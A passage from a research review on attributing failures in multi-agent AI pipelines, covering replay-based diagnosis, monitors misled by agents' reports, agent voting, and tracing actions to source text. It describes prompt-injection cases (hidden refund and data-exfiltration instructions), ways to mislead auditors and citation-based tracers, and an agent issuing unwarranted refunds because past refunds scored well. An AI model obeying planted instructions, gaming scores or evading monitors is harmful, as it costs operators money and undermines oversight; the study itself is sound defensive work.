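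A correction from someone who knows the answer shows that the step could have saved the run, but not that the agent could have known what to do. If a customer's record contains the wrong street and the supplier agent copies it, an analyser that knows the right street can fix the supplier's step and the parcel will arrive. The supplier agent then gets the blame, although it made no mistake given the information it had.

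The search can also stop at the wrong step by chance, because it tries each correction once and stops at the first success. Suppose every rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding whatever the correction. If the real error is at the eleventh step, the search will stop too early about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Redrawing one decision

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids the answer key by asking the same agent to decide again. He writes a run as

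τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

where s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is what the tool returned, and y is a score from 0 to 1 for the outcome. Before each action the agent has a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, its list of tools and all the messages so far. Shah defines five ways to intervene at a step.

| Intervention | Example in the order pipeline |
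|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same agent | The dispatch agent chooses a van again, with the same information |
| Force a particular action | The engineer assigns the nearest van |
| Replace what a tool returned | The map tool shows the van's true position |
| Edit the history | The engineer deletes a misleading note from the supplier agent |
| Swap the model from that step onwards | A different model takes over |

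Because agents behave partly at random, Shah repeats each intervention many times and compares how often the run goes wrong.

Redrawing a choice can make an irrelevant step appear to matter exactly as much as the decisive one. Suppose the supplier agent's choice of box has no effect on delivery, and the dispatch agent picks the wrong van 40% of the time. In the failed run, it picked the wrong van. If the engineer redraws that choice, the order fails in 40% of reruns instead of 100%. Redrawing the choice of box also gives 40%, because the dispatch agent then has to choose again too.

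Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step where redrawing still makes a clear difference. A difference is clear if its confidence interval, the range of effects consistent with the reruns, excludes zero. Redrawing the courier agent's route makes no difference once the wrong van is on its way, so the rule selects the dispatch agent's choice. In Shah's own example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to obey, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The rule selects the decision to obey instead of the tool call that carried it out.

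The rule's result can depend on the number of reruns, since a weak effect at a later step becomes clear only with enough of them. Redrawing also misses mistakes that an agent always makes. If the dispatch agent picks the wrong van every time, redrawing its choice changes nothing and the step appears harmless. To detect that mistake, the engineer has to force a different action or swap the model.

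Another problem arises when a failure requires errors at two steps. Suppose a parcel goes astray only if the supplier agent records the wrong street and a checking agent misses it, and each of them errs 30% of the time when redrawn. With both errors in place, the parcel always goes astray. Redrawing either step alone lowers the failure rate to 30%, and redrawing both lowers it to 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

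Redrawing the check while keeping the supplier's error reduces failures by 70 points, and redrawing the supplier's step while keeping the original check does the same. These effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps reduces failures by only 91. Once one step has been redrawn, redrawing the other reduces failures by only 21 more points. The Shapley value averages a step's effects in the two situations, so each step gets (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points of blame.

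Shah tested this on a synthetic model with the same total effect of 0.91 and a third step that had no effect. His program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third. The unrounded estimates added up to 0.909. In this case, the point-of-commitment rule would name only the checking agent, because the check is the last point where redrawing helps. The Who&When rule would name only the supplier agent.

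These results show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but not how often the method finds the right step in a real agent's failure. Shah validated both estimators only on synthetic models in which he had planted the causes, and his demonstrations with agents used mock tools.

### Lucky reruns

Luan and colleagues measured how much the result of a rerun can change when no step is altered. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when they restarted the task from the beginning, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and then continued live. The advantage of replay was about 10 percentage points when it reused two or three steps and 26 percentage points when it reused nine or more.

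They then gave the systems three fresh attempts at each failed task. The systems passed 6.9% of them with no guidance, compared with 4.3% when they first reflected on their failed answer and 3.7% when a separate critic advised them. The systems also failed 85 of 162 reruns of tasks they had originally passed.

A rerun can also pass without fixing the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system failed because the web pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather records. On a rerun it still had no records, but it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

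One replay fixed 20% of the failures when a judge flagged a suspicious step and supplied a repair instruction, compared with 3.7% when the replay started from a random step. Because the judge supplied both, the experiment can't show whether the choice of step or the instruction mattered more.

### ReplayRCA and the placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) subtracts the effect of luck directly. Its tests run in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents called workers use up to 17 tools to search records, issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. In one kind of task, a worker must compensate a customer for late deliveries. It has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. Other tasks involve product recalls and damaged stock. A program scores the work by checking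 the final records exactly, down to the cent, without a judge model.

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that a second attempt would not fix. They kept a task only if the worker failed at least two of three attempts. They then restarted the failed run five times from just before its first irreversible action, repeating that action each time, and kept the run only if at most one restart succeeded. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps.

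Each of 13 models was then given every failed run and told that the run had failed, but not why. The model had to name one step and one action to replace it. Five times, the software restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the same worker continue alone. The software discarded or shortened any free text in the action, so the model couldn't pass advice to the worker.

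For comparison, the software also ran a placebo. It restored the same state, repeated the worker's original action, and let the worker continue another five times. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

Here t is the chosen step, aₜ is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

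Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 at that setting. There were five failures that no model repaired.

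The placebo was necessary because the worker succeeded in 27.7% of continuations when the software chose a step at random and repeated the original action, without any diagnosis. Subtracting the placebo brought the score to −0.6. The 27.7% is surprisingly high, because the same failures had recovered only 3.5% of the time during selection. Canale and Soulis don't explain the gap, but the subtraction removes the effect of luck whatever its size.

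Always blaming the last step does poorly here, although it matches the labels well on some benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to change the last one. When models were free to choose any step and chose the last, 90% of continuations succeeded, but these were mostly runs where the worker had left out a single action at the end.

Changing the step that most other models had chosen tended to work better, with an average gain of 48.1, compared with 30.5 for other steps.

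### One refund, thirteen diagnoses

In one run, the worker issued a series of refunds for late deliveries, emailed the customer and finished after 44 steps. The checker found one fault, a missing or incomplete email. The 13 models proposed four different repairs. Nine of the models proposed sending a different email, with slightly different results.

| Replacement | Models | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
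|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: raise the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

In the last row, the original refund was correct, so changing it guaranteed a failure. In the placebo runs, the software left the refund alone and restarted from that point. The worker then succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it had another chance to write the email.

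Five reruns are too few to judge one agent with confidence. If a replacement made no difference, a gap as wide as 5 successes against 1 would occur about 5% of the time, and 3 against 0 about 17%, by Fisher's exact test. The average over 62 failures is much more reliable than any single result. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures a second time, its average changed by only 3.5 points, but it named a different step in about a quarter of cases.

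### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The same study tested five models as live supervisors. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor received the run so far and the action the worker was about to take. It could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. It was not told whether the run would fail. The test mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty to reflect the interruption.

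| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Effect on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining failures after the event than at preventing them live. On the same 62 failing runs, it scored +45.2 for explaining and +30.6 for preventing, a difference of 14.5 points (p = 0.002). The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant difference between them.

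How it intervened live may explain this. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the worker read a document or look up a record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to step in early. The worker then had the right information but still had to make the later decision alone, and could repeat its mistake. After the event, the same model usually corrected the mistaken action directly.

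False alarms did almost no harm in this test, because the worker nearly always finished the task anyway. They would matter more where interruptions are very disruptive or where few runs fail. More than two-thirds of the test runs were heading for failure, far more than in a working pipeline.

The supervisors might also have recognised the workers instead of the mistakes, since 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger worker that produced none of the failures. Canale and Soulis checked this by adding more successes from the weaker workers. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker workers' successes and 18% of the stronger worker's. If they had been recognising the workers, they would have raised false alarms more often on the weaker workers' successes.

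All of these results come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The researchers also tried to collect failures from the stronger worker, but it produced only three repeated failures in 210 attempts, and all three disappeared on restart. Replaying stable failures therefore reveals little about the occasional mistakes of a good agent, which are mostly what a monitor of a mature pipeline has to explain.

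### A repair can miss the cause

A successful repair shows that one change would have been enough to save the run, but not where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the worker read the policy or correcting the amount can save the run, and their score accepts both repairs. In the earlier refund example, looking up an order at step 34 often led to success even though the only recorded fault was in the email at step 43.

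The difference matters more when the steps belong to different agents. Suppose the supplier agent records the wrong street, and a replay makes the courier agent phone the customer before it sets off, so the parcel arrives. The replay shows that the courier agent could have prevented the failed delivery, but not that it had a duty to call. An engineer may well want to add the phone call anyway.

A failed repair also doesn't clear an agent of fault. In case B, either of two delays was enough to make the order late, so the order would still be late in a replay that changed only one step at a time, and neither agent would appear to matter. Failures in ReplayRCA with three or more kinds of error in the final records were likewise hard to fix, with an average repair of only +13.4 points.

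Sometimes the agents don't carry out the change. Ma and colleagues run each test three times and allow for this when they classify the results. They treat a diagnosis as validated if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two reruns but make little progress. On one set of 99 tests, they validated 16 diagnoses, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive. In one of these, they told a web-browsing agent to jump to the foot of an article. The agent had no tool for doing so and scrolled down a single page, so the test couldn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

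They also found failures for which blaming one agent makes little sense. In one run, an orchestrator agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting the problem, the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. Both agents made mistakes, but correcting the instruction would reveal only the orchestrator's.

### What a replay cannot restore

In OpsWorld, a refund is an entry in a simulated database. If an engineer reran the same steps on a live system, the company would pay the customer again. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. To use replay, an operator needs a copy of the pipeline in which agents can repeat such actions safely. Some parts of a pipeline cannot be copied, such as a human courier's trip through a particular day's traffic.

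The outside world can also change between the run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia's server answered a request during the original run but refused it during the replay because the server had received too many requests.

Hosted models can add variation of their own, even at temperature 0, because providers process requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model at temperature 1. None of the four comparable pairs of replies matched, whereas all 34 repeated calls matched on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but an operator using a hosted model should plan to compare success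 rates over many reruns.

A restored state can be incomplete even when no model is involved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and let a fixed program continue from each. The restored copies had identical checksums and behaved identically to each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

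Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed this error, nor would checking the final results, which were the same every time. The researchers therefore want anyone who publishes a replay to report how often an unedited rerun matches the original, a measurement they call a replay certificate.

Researchers must choose what counts as a match between a rerun and the original. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched in 42 runs. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, all three matched in 68. Most of that gap was harmless, because 25 of the mismatches began with only a different expiry time on a login token. When they ignored the printed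 text, the two methods matched 66 and 70 runs.

Restored states that passed all three checks could still behave differently. In one case, both methods reproduced the outputs, the database and the test results. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program from each restored state. The program logged out and tried to use an earlier login token to add an entry to a playlist. The token still worked in only one of the two states. A monitor that compared two agents' actions from those states could blame one agent for a difference that neither caused.

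## Experiments in which the monitor relies on the agents' own reports

A replay needs a copy of the whole pipeline, which often nobody has. If three companies run the supplier, dispatch and courier agents, each may keep its records private and send the others only a short report. The report can contain an observation, such as "received the order at 9:20", and a conclusion, such as "the delay probably began at the supplier". A monitor that reads only reports has less evidence than one with a full trace, and it also reads the agents' opinions about who is to blame. Arslan used a simulated supply chain to measure how those opinions affect the monitor's verdict.

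### A supply chain with one planted defect

The chain has six steps: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. A different agent handles each step and sees only what its company's server gives it. After finishing its step, the agent reports whether it noticed a problem, what kind, which step it suspects, and why.

Arslan planted one defect in each faulty run, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The defect entered at one of the first five links, because no agent follows the sixth to notice it. Each of those links was the source in 96 of the 480 base cases, so always blaming the same link would be right 20% of the time. Every case also had a twin with no defect. GPT-4.1 Mini ran all the agents in one version of the experiment and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran them in the other, and each version used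 345,600 requests. The agents never saw each other's reports. A different model, Qwen3-30B, acted as auditor and had to name the link where the defect had entered.

Arslan began the experiment with a different question and registered a prediction that agents would flag fewer defects when told responsibility was shared than when told it was theirs alone, and that this gap would widen as more companies took part. The gap didn't widen for either model. The main finding came from an exploratory follow-up, so it deserves more caution than a confirmed prediction would, although some later replications had protocols fixed in advance.

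### Deleting one clause

The auditor read either the agents' reports or the raw documentation of the same runs. In the follow-up, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports. The table shows how often the auditor named the right link.

| Chain | Did any agent suspect the right link? | Full reports | Reports without the clause | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
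| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When all the agents' suspicions were wrong, the auditor's accuracy was 4.1%, far worse than guessing, because 94.4% of the links it named were ones the agents had suggested. It could therefore have been right at most 5.6% of the time. The raw documents show that the same model could often find the defect by itself.

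That comparison alone can't show that the agents' opinions caused the errors, because the documents also contain more information than the reports. Deleting the clause provides better evidence because the observations stayed the same. Without the clause, accuracy on the GPT chain rose by 41.2 points where the agents were wrong and fell by 14.7 where they were right. On the Claude chain, it rose by 26.7 and fell by 9.0. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

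The free text might still have revealed the answer, so Arslan left out every run in which the text named the right step or company. This removed only four of the 5,864 GPT runs with wrong suspicions, but 31.5% of the Claude runs with wrong suspicions, which reduced the gain for Claude to 20.1 points.

Whether an operator should delete the clause depends on how often the agents are wrong. Arslan writes the net effect as

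Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct).

On the Claude chain, all the agents missed the true origin in 2,407 of 8,846 runs (27.2%). A 26.7-point gain in those runs and a 9.0-point loss in the rest give a net gain of 0.7 points (0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0). This is consistent with the small rise in overall accuracy, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

Deleting the clause gains as much accuracy as it loses when the agents are wrong about 25% of the time on the Claude chain and about 26% on the GPT chain. GPT's agents were wrong in about 60% of runs, so deleting the clause should clearly help there, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The formula gives a gain of 18.6 points, but Arslan reports that overall accuracy rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

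An operator could estimate the agents' error rate by planting known faults in test runs, as Arslan suggests. The estimate would be useful only if real faults resembled the planted ones.

### Stronger auditors and a software pipeline

Arslan repeated the test with stronger auditors on about 200 runs per condition, and then repeated it in a software toolchain where six vendors handle steps from source intake to release. The table covers only runs where no agent suspected the right link.

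| Test | GPT-4.1 Mini chain, with clause → without | Claude Haiku 4.5 chain, with clause → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | 5.0% → 28.1% | 16.0% → 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | 13.5% → 52.5% | 46.0% → 76.5% |
| Software toolchain | 6.8% → 54.5% | 11.5% → 72.6% |

The clause made results worse in all six comparisons. Using a stronger model does not reliably fix the problem. With the clause removed, GPT-5 found the origin less often than the much smaller Qwen model did on the GPT chain. Auditors newer than these may be more independent.

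The loss from deleting a correct suspicion was less consistent. With the stronger auditors it ranged from 1.5 to 30.0 points, and two of the four intervals included zero. The software toolchain showed no clear loss on either chain, probably because its records contained enough evidence to locate the defect without help.

### Accusations when nothing was wrong

Arslan also gave the auditor runs without a defect and told it there might or might not be one. In 7,996 clean runs where every agent stayed silent, it accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs on the GPT chain and 62.6% on the Claude chain.

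On the Claude chain, the auditor reported a defect in 74.7% of the clean runs with a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the runs that had a defect. It was responding to the agents' alarms more than to the defects. Its perfect record on runs without alarms is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise good work.

The auditor also accepted a false claim in its own instructions. An earlier version of the prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean, silent runs. An operator who asks which agent caused a failure before confirming that there was one may be given a name even when nothing went wrong.

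### Agents that seemed to excuse themselves

The agents' suspicions at first looked self-serving. When each link belonged to a different company, GPT's agents named the right link in 37.2% of cases where the defect began at another company, but in only 6.1% of cases where it began at their own. Claude's agents named the right link in 63.8% and 18.5% of these cases, respectively.

Arslan traced this gap to the agents' position in the chain. With six companies, "my own company" refers to a single link in the chain. The agent at that link finds the defect in the material it just received, so it reasonably concludes that the problem came from upstream.

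In runs where one company owned all six links, no agent had another company to blame, but the accuracy of the agent one step after the defect still varied from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where in the chain the defect began. Dividing the chain among three companies changed this accuracy little at the same positions, for example from 97.7% to 97.6% and from 16.4% to 17.3%.

A monitor that treated a low rate of self-blame as a sign of dishonesty would therefore penalise agents for their position in the pipeline. The experiment did not test deliberately false reports.

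### Opinions that survive access to the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the problem disappears when the auditor can check the facts itself. Its four judges could read an agent's full record, run code and query databases. Each judge first gave a verdict unaided, then saw an added sentence saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

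This false sentence led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one run, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent. In most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals (67% and 75%), the judge similarly found the right answer and then deferred to the expert. Smaller judges more often stopped checking early or invented supporting evidence.

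A one-line warning not to rely on earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced helpful reversals, in which the added sentence corrected a mistaken judge, from 30% to 12%. Arslan found the same kind of trade-off by deleting the clause.

Hiding an opinion from the judge may not help if the opinion has already influenced the evidence. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, studied a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. The pipeline's usual prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk score. With that prompt, all four judge models followed the score on each of 24 real transactions, although the evidence stayed the same.

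The researchers then hid the score from the judge, but the agent that gathered the evidence had seen it and had investigated differently as a result. Features such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors distinguished high-score from low-score cases fairly well (AUC 0.80, where 0.5 is chance). Arslan's experiment avoided this problem because no agent saw another's suspicions while it worked. In a real pipeline, though, a dispatch agent that has read "the supplier is unreliable" may check the supplier's paperwork more closely and find more faults in it.

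*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with and without the material from other agents. This would reveal the effect of another agent's opinion if the judge reads it directly, but not if the opinion has already shaped the evidence.

### Letting the agents vote

These results make agents look like poor witnesses, but Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, got better verdicts from agents than from a single judge. Their procedure has five steps:

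1. A separate model lists every component where the failure could have begun, including equipment and people.
2. Each agent reviews its own part of the session log and writes an assessment of itself and the others.
3. The agents read one another's assessments and ask each other questions.
4. Each agent votes privately for one component, several or none.
5. A program counts the votes.

The researchers tested the procedure on 121 runs from Who&When and on BLAME, a new suite with two settings. In RehabTeam, three agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children. In TradingAgents, twelve agents play the roles in an investment firm. The researchers planted faults in agents and, in RehabTeam, also in a sensor and a simulated parent's behaviour.

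In eight of nine comparisons (three models on each of three sets of runs), the full procedure outscored a single judge that read the whole log. The exception was GPT-OSS 120B on RehabTeam, where the procedure scored 29.3% and the judge scored 32.0%.

The agents were much better than the single judge at tracing a fault to the start of the pipeline. In RehabTeam, the agent playing the diagnosing doctor acts first. In 180 trials where that agent was at fault, the single judge identified the fault correctly three times, while the full procedure, which uses the agents' reports, did so 45 times. The judge usually blamed a later agent or reported no fault.

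The third step, in which the agents compared notes, did more harm than good. Without it, the private votes beat the single judge in all nine comparisons, significantly in eight. The damage was greatest in TradingAgents:

| Model | Single judge | Private votes without sharing | Votes after reading all assessments | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
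| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

In the TradingAgents logs, one data feed gives financial results from after the simulated date. This is harmless, but most agents mentioned it in their assessments, which drew attention to the analyst who used the feed. After reading those assessments, many agents kept their original suspect and added this analyst. Such additions can make the analyst win the vote even if nobody withdraws a correct vote. For example, if five of the twelve agents vote for the real culprit, the rest abstain, and all twelve then add the analyst, the analyst wins by 12 votes to 5.

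The comparison with the single judge somewhat favors the vote-counting program, which knew how many components were at fault and named exactly that many. The judge was not told the number, and its answer counted as correct only if it named every faulty component and no others. This probably made a real difference. In the full procedure on TradingAgents, no DeepSeek agent cast an exactly correct vote in more than 8% of runs, but the vote count gave the correct answer in 66.7%. The votes usually included the faulty component along with components that were not at fault, and the judge would have scored zero for such an answer.

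The votes are also expensive. On BLAME, the version without sharing used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single judge.

### Checking how each agent used what it received

BLADE, Guo and colleagues' method for checking handoffs between agents, needs the full trace. It uses Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Jev estimates which earlier step each step relied on most. BLADE then selects up to two likely sources and queries Jev about how the later step used each one. The possible answers include faithful use, misreading, passing on an existing error, correcting an error, and "unverified adoption" (treating an unverified claim as fact).

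Finally, Jev reads the whole trace again, together with these findings, and chooses the decisive error. It also gets a note that the findings may be wrong and that it should check them. It can choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, BLADE identified the right step 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% when Jev simply read the whole trace. The gains on individual sets ranged from 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. On naturally occurring failures, BLADE got four more answers right out of 58 for hand-built systems and five more out of 126 for algorithm-built ones.

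The handoff findings were also much more accurate for planted errors than for natural failures. When BLADE found that a decision had introduced an error, that decision was the labelled one 59.5% of the time in the largest planted set but only 11.9% of the time in Who&When. For an operator investigating natural failures, such a finding is a reason to read the step, but that step will usually not be the decisive one.

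### Why the three results can all be right

Arslan's auditor took a suspicion from a report and repeated it as a verdict, which is unverified adoption by BLADE's definitions. BLADE has the original messages, so it can compare what an agent received with what that agent did, whereas Arslan's auditor had only the starting documentation and the agents' accounts of everything else.

Replacing Arslan's auditor with any kind of vote would not have solved the problem, because in about 60% of the GPT runs no agent named the true origin. POIROT's agents must have had more accurate suspicions to begin with, probably for two reasons.

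They judged the run afterwards, when they could see their part of the log and knew that something had gone wrong. Arslan's agents filed their reports as they worked, before anyone had established that there was a defect.

POIROT's agents also abstained more often than Arslan's. On TradingAgents, 55% of GPT-OSS 20B's votes were empty after the self-assessment and 31% were exactly right, so about two-thirds of the non-empty votes were correct. Arslan's agents could leave the suspected origin blank, but did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the reports that raised an alarm. An operator who requires every agent to name a suspect may therefore collect mostly guesses.

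Copies of one model can make the same mistake even when they don't communicate. Arslan's agents never read each other's reports, but GPT-4.1 Mini still blamed the first link in 95% of the runs with a missing record. POIROT's agents also shared a model, but their different roles and logs may have made their errors less alike.

Neither POIROT nor BLADE shows how often its method would accuse an agent after a successful run, because every run in both studies contained a failure. POIROT also tells the agents at the start that a hazardous event has occurred. Given how Arslan's auditor reacted to a similar statement, it would be worth testing the votes on successful runs before using them to assign penalties.

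Arslan suggests that reports keep observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an operator can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. The seller in the order pipeline could have its monitor reach a verdict from the times and documents alone, then compare that verdict with the agents' suspicions and send disagreements to a person. Chaughule and colleagues tried a similar arrangement. They hid the scores from the judge and sent cases where it disagreed with a fixed rule to human reviewers. With both judge models they tested, all eight illicit transactions in the sample reached a reviewer, but so did 73% of the legitimate ones with one model and all of them with the other.

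## When a participant tries to shift the blame

Arslan's agents were often wrong about where a defect began, but none was trying to mislead the auditor. In the order pipeline, someone could mislead an auditor deliberately in at least three ways. The company that runs the dispatch agent could alter the log after a late delivery. An outsider could hide an instruction in a message that one of the agents reads. Or the dispatch agent could hold orders back only when a rival company's courier agent will carry them, so that the rival's agent looks slow.

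A log that nobody can alter would solve only the first problem. It would store the hidden instruction, but the monitor would still have to work out that it led to the action. In the third case, every entry in the log is true. If the rival's courier agent had declined the order, another courier would have delivered it on time, so an accurate causal analysis counts the rival's agent as a cause.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

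An agent may treat text from an email or a web page as an instruction, even though nobody with authority over the agent wrote it. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. Shah's refund example is such an attack, with the instruction hidden in a customer's message.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that issues an equally unwarranted refund without any attacker. The customer asked only for an update on a delayed shipment, but the agent's memory showed that earlier refunds had earned high scores, and it wrongly applied that lesson to this case.

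The two refunds would look the same in the company's accounts, but responsibility for them differs. In Shah's example, the attacker wrote the text that set off the refund and intended the result. The agent's action was also a cause, since the company would have kept its money if the agent had refused. Whether the agent breached a duty depends on its instructions. It broke a rule if they allowed refunds only for lost goods. If they required it to follow any request in a customer's message, it followed a bad rule, and the designer is at fault. In either case, the designer may share the fault for letting an agent that reads strangers' messages pay out without approval.

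Nobody attacked the system in the memory case, so the questions are whether the agent broke its refund policy and whether the designer should have let past scores influence refunds at all.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

To tell these cases apart, a monitor has to find the text that led to the refund. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, present a tool that picks out the K passages that contributed most to a model's output, where the user chooses K. It works in four steps:

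1. Split everything the model read into passages, and put the passages into a small number of groups.
2. Score each group by how much more likely the output becomes when the model also sees that group. The main version uses the Shapley value.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat until every group is a single passage.

The search discards most of the text early, so it needs far fewer calls to the model than scoring every passage separately. Wang and colleagues also average only the largest 20% of the increases, because a passage may matter only when another is already in the model's input.

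One test of TracLLM used long stories with a malicious instruction planted five times. Of the passages TracLLM picked, 96% contained planted text, and it found 84% of all the passages containing planted text. When three copies were planted, removing the five passages TracLLM picked cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 2%. Each trace took about 11 minutes.

Simpler methods did worse. Removing one passage at a time and checking for a change was right for only 21% of the passages it picked. It failed for the same reason that the but-for test fails in case B. Any one copy of the instruction was enough, so removing another made little difference. Asking a model to cite the responsible passages is much faster, but an attacker can write the planted text to mislead it. On one set of questions with planted false facts, GPT-4o's precision fell from 88% to 50% when the researchers wrote the planted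 text this way.

TracLLM always returns K passages, even if nobody planted any, so someone must first establish that the output was wrong. A passage can also cause harm when its author meant none. For example, the tool can trace Google's advice to put glue on pizza back to a joke on Reddit.

Qian and colleagues trace an agent's action through the steps of a run by revealing the history to the model one step at a time and measuring how much more likely the action becomes. Within the most influential steps, they then look for the sentences that had the greatest effect. In one run, an assistant received an email with a planted instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the method correctly identified that instruction. About 94% of the time, the highest-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked, but the test covered only eight runs, which the researchers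 had designed themselves.

Planted instructions may be easier to trace than ordinary mistakes. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on questions about where an agent's action came from. For unsafe actions, the paper's own system named the right source 94.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98.8% of the time. For actions affected by an earlier failure, they did so only 41.6% and 22.2% of the time. The two kinds of question used different collections of runs, which may explain part of the gap. The paper also warns that these traces do not assign responsibility to individuals.

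An operator can ask a similar question before the agent acts. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether the user's request supports a tool call or outside content is driving it. If that check had stopped the refund, there would have been no loss to assign fault for.

### A signed record

These tracing tools assume that the log is genuine. Du and Chen designed Audita for disputes in which the parties may not trust one another's logs. They trace part of the idea to PeerReview, a 2007 system for networks of computers. Every computer in PeerReview signed its messages, and others checked its log against what a correct program would have done. PeerReview could then tie a detected fault to a particular computer, and a correct computer could always rebut a false accusation. That check doesn't carry over directly to language models, because no reference program defines their correct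 output.

In Audita, each message has five parts:

m = (a, π, C, φ, σ).

Here a is the author, π the content, C the earlier messages the author is acting on, φ the effect the author promises to bring about, and σ a digital signature that only the holder of the author's secret key can produce. For example, in a message assigning an order, the dispatch agent cites the supplier agent's release notice and promises that the order will appear in the courier agent's queue.

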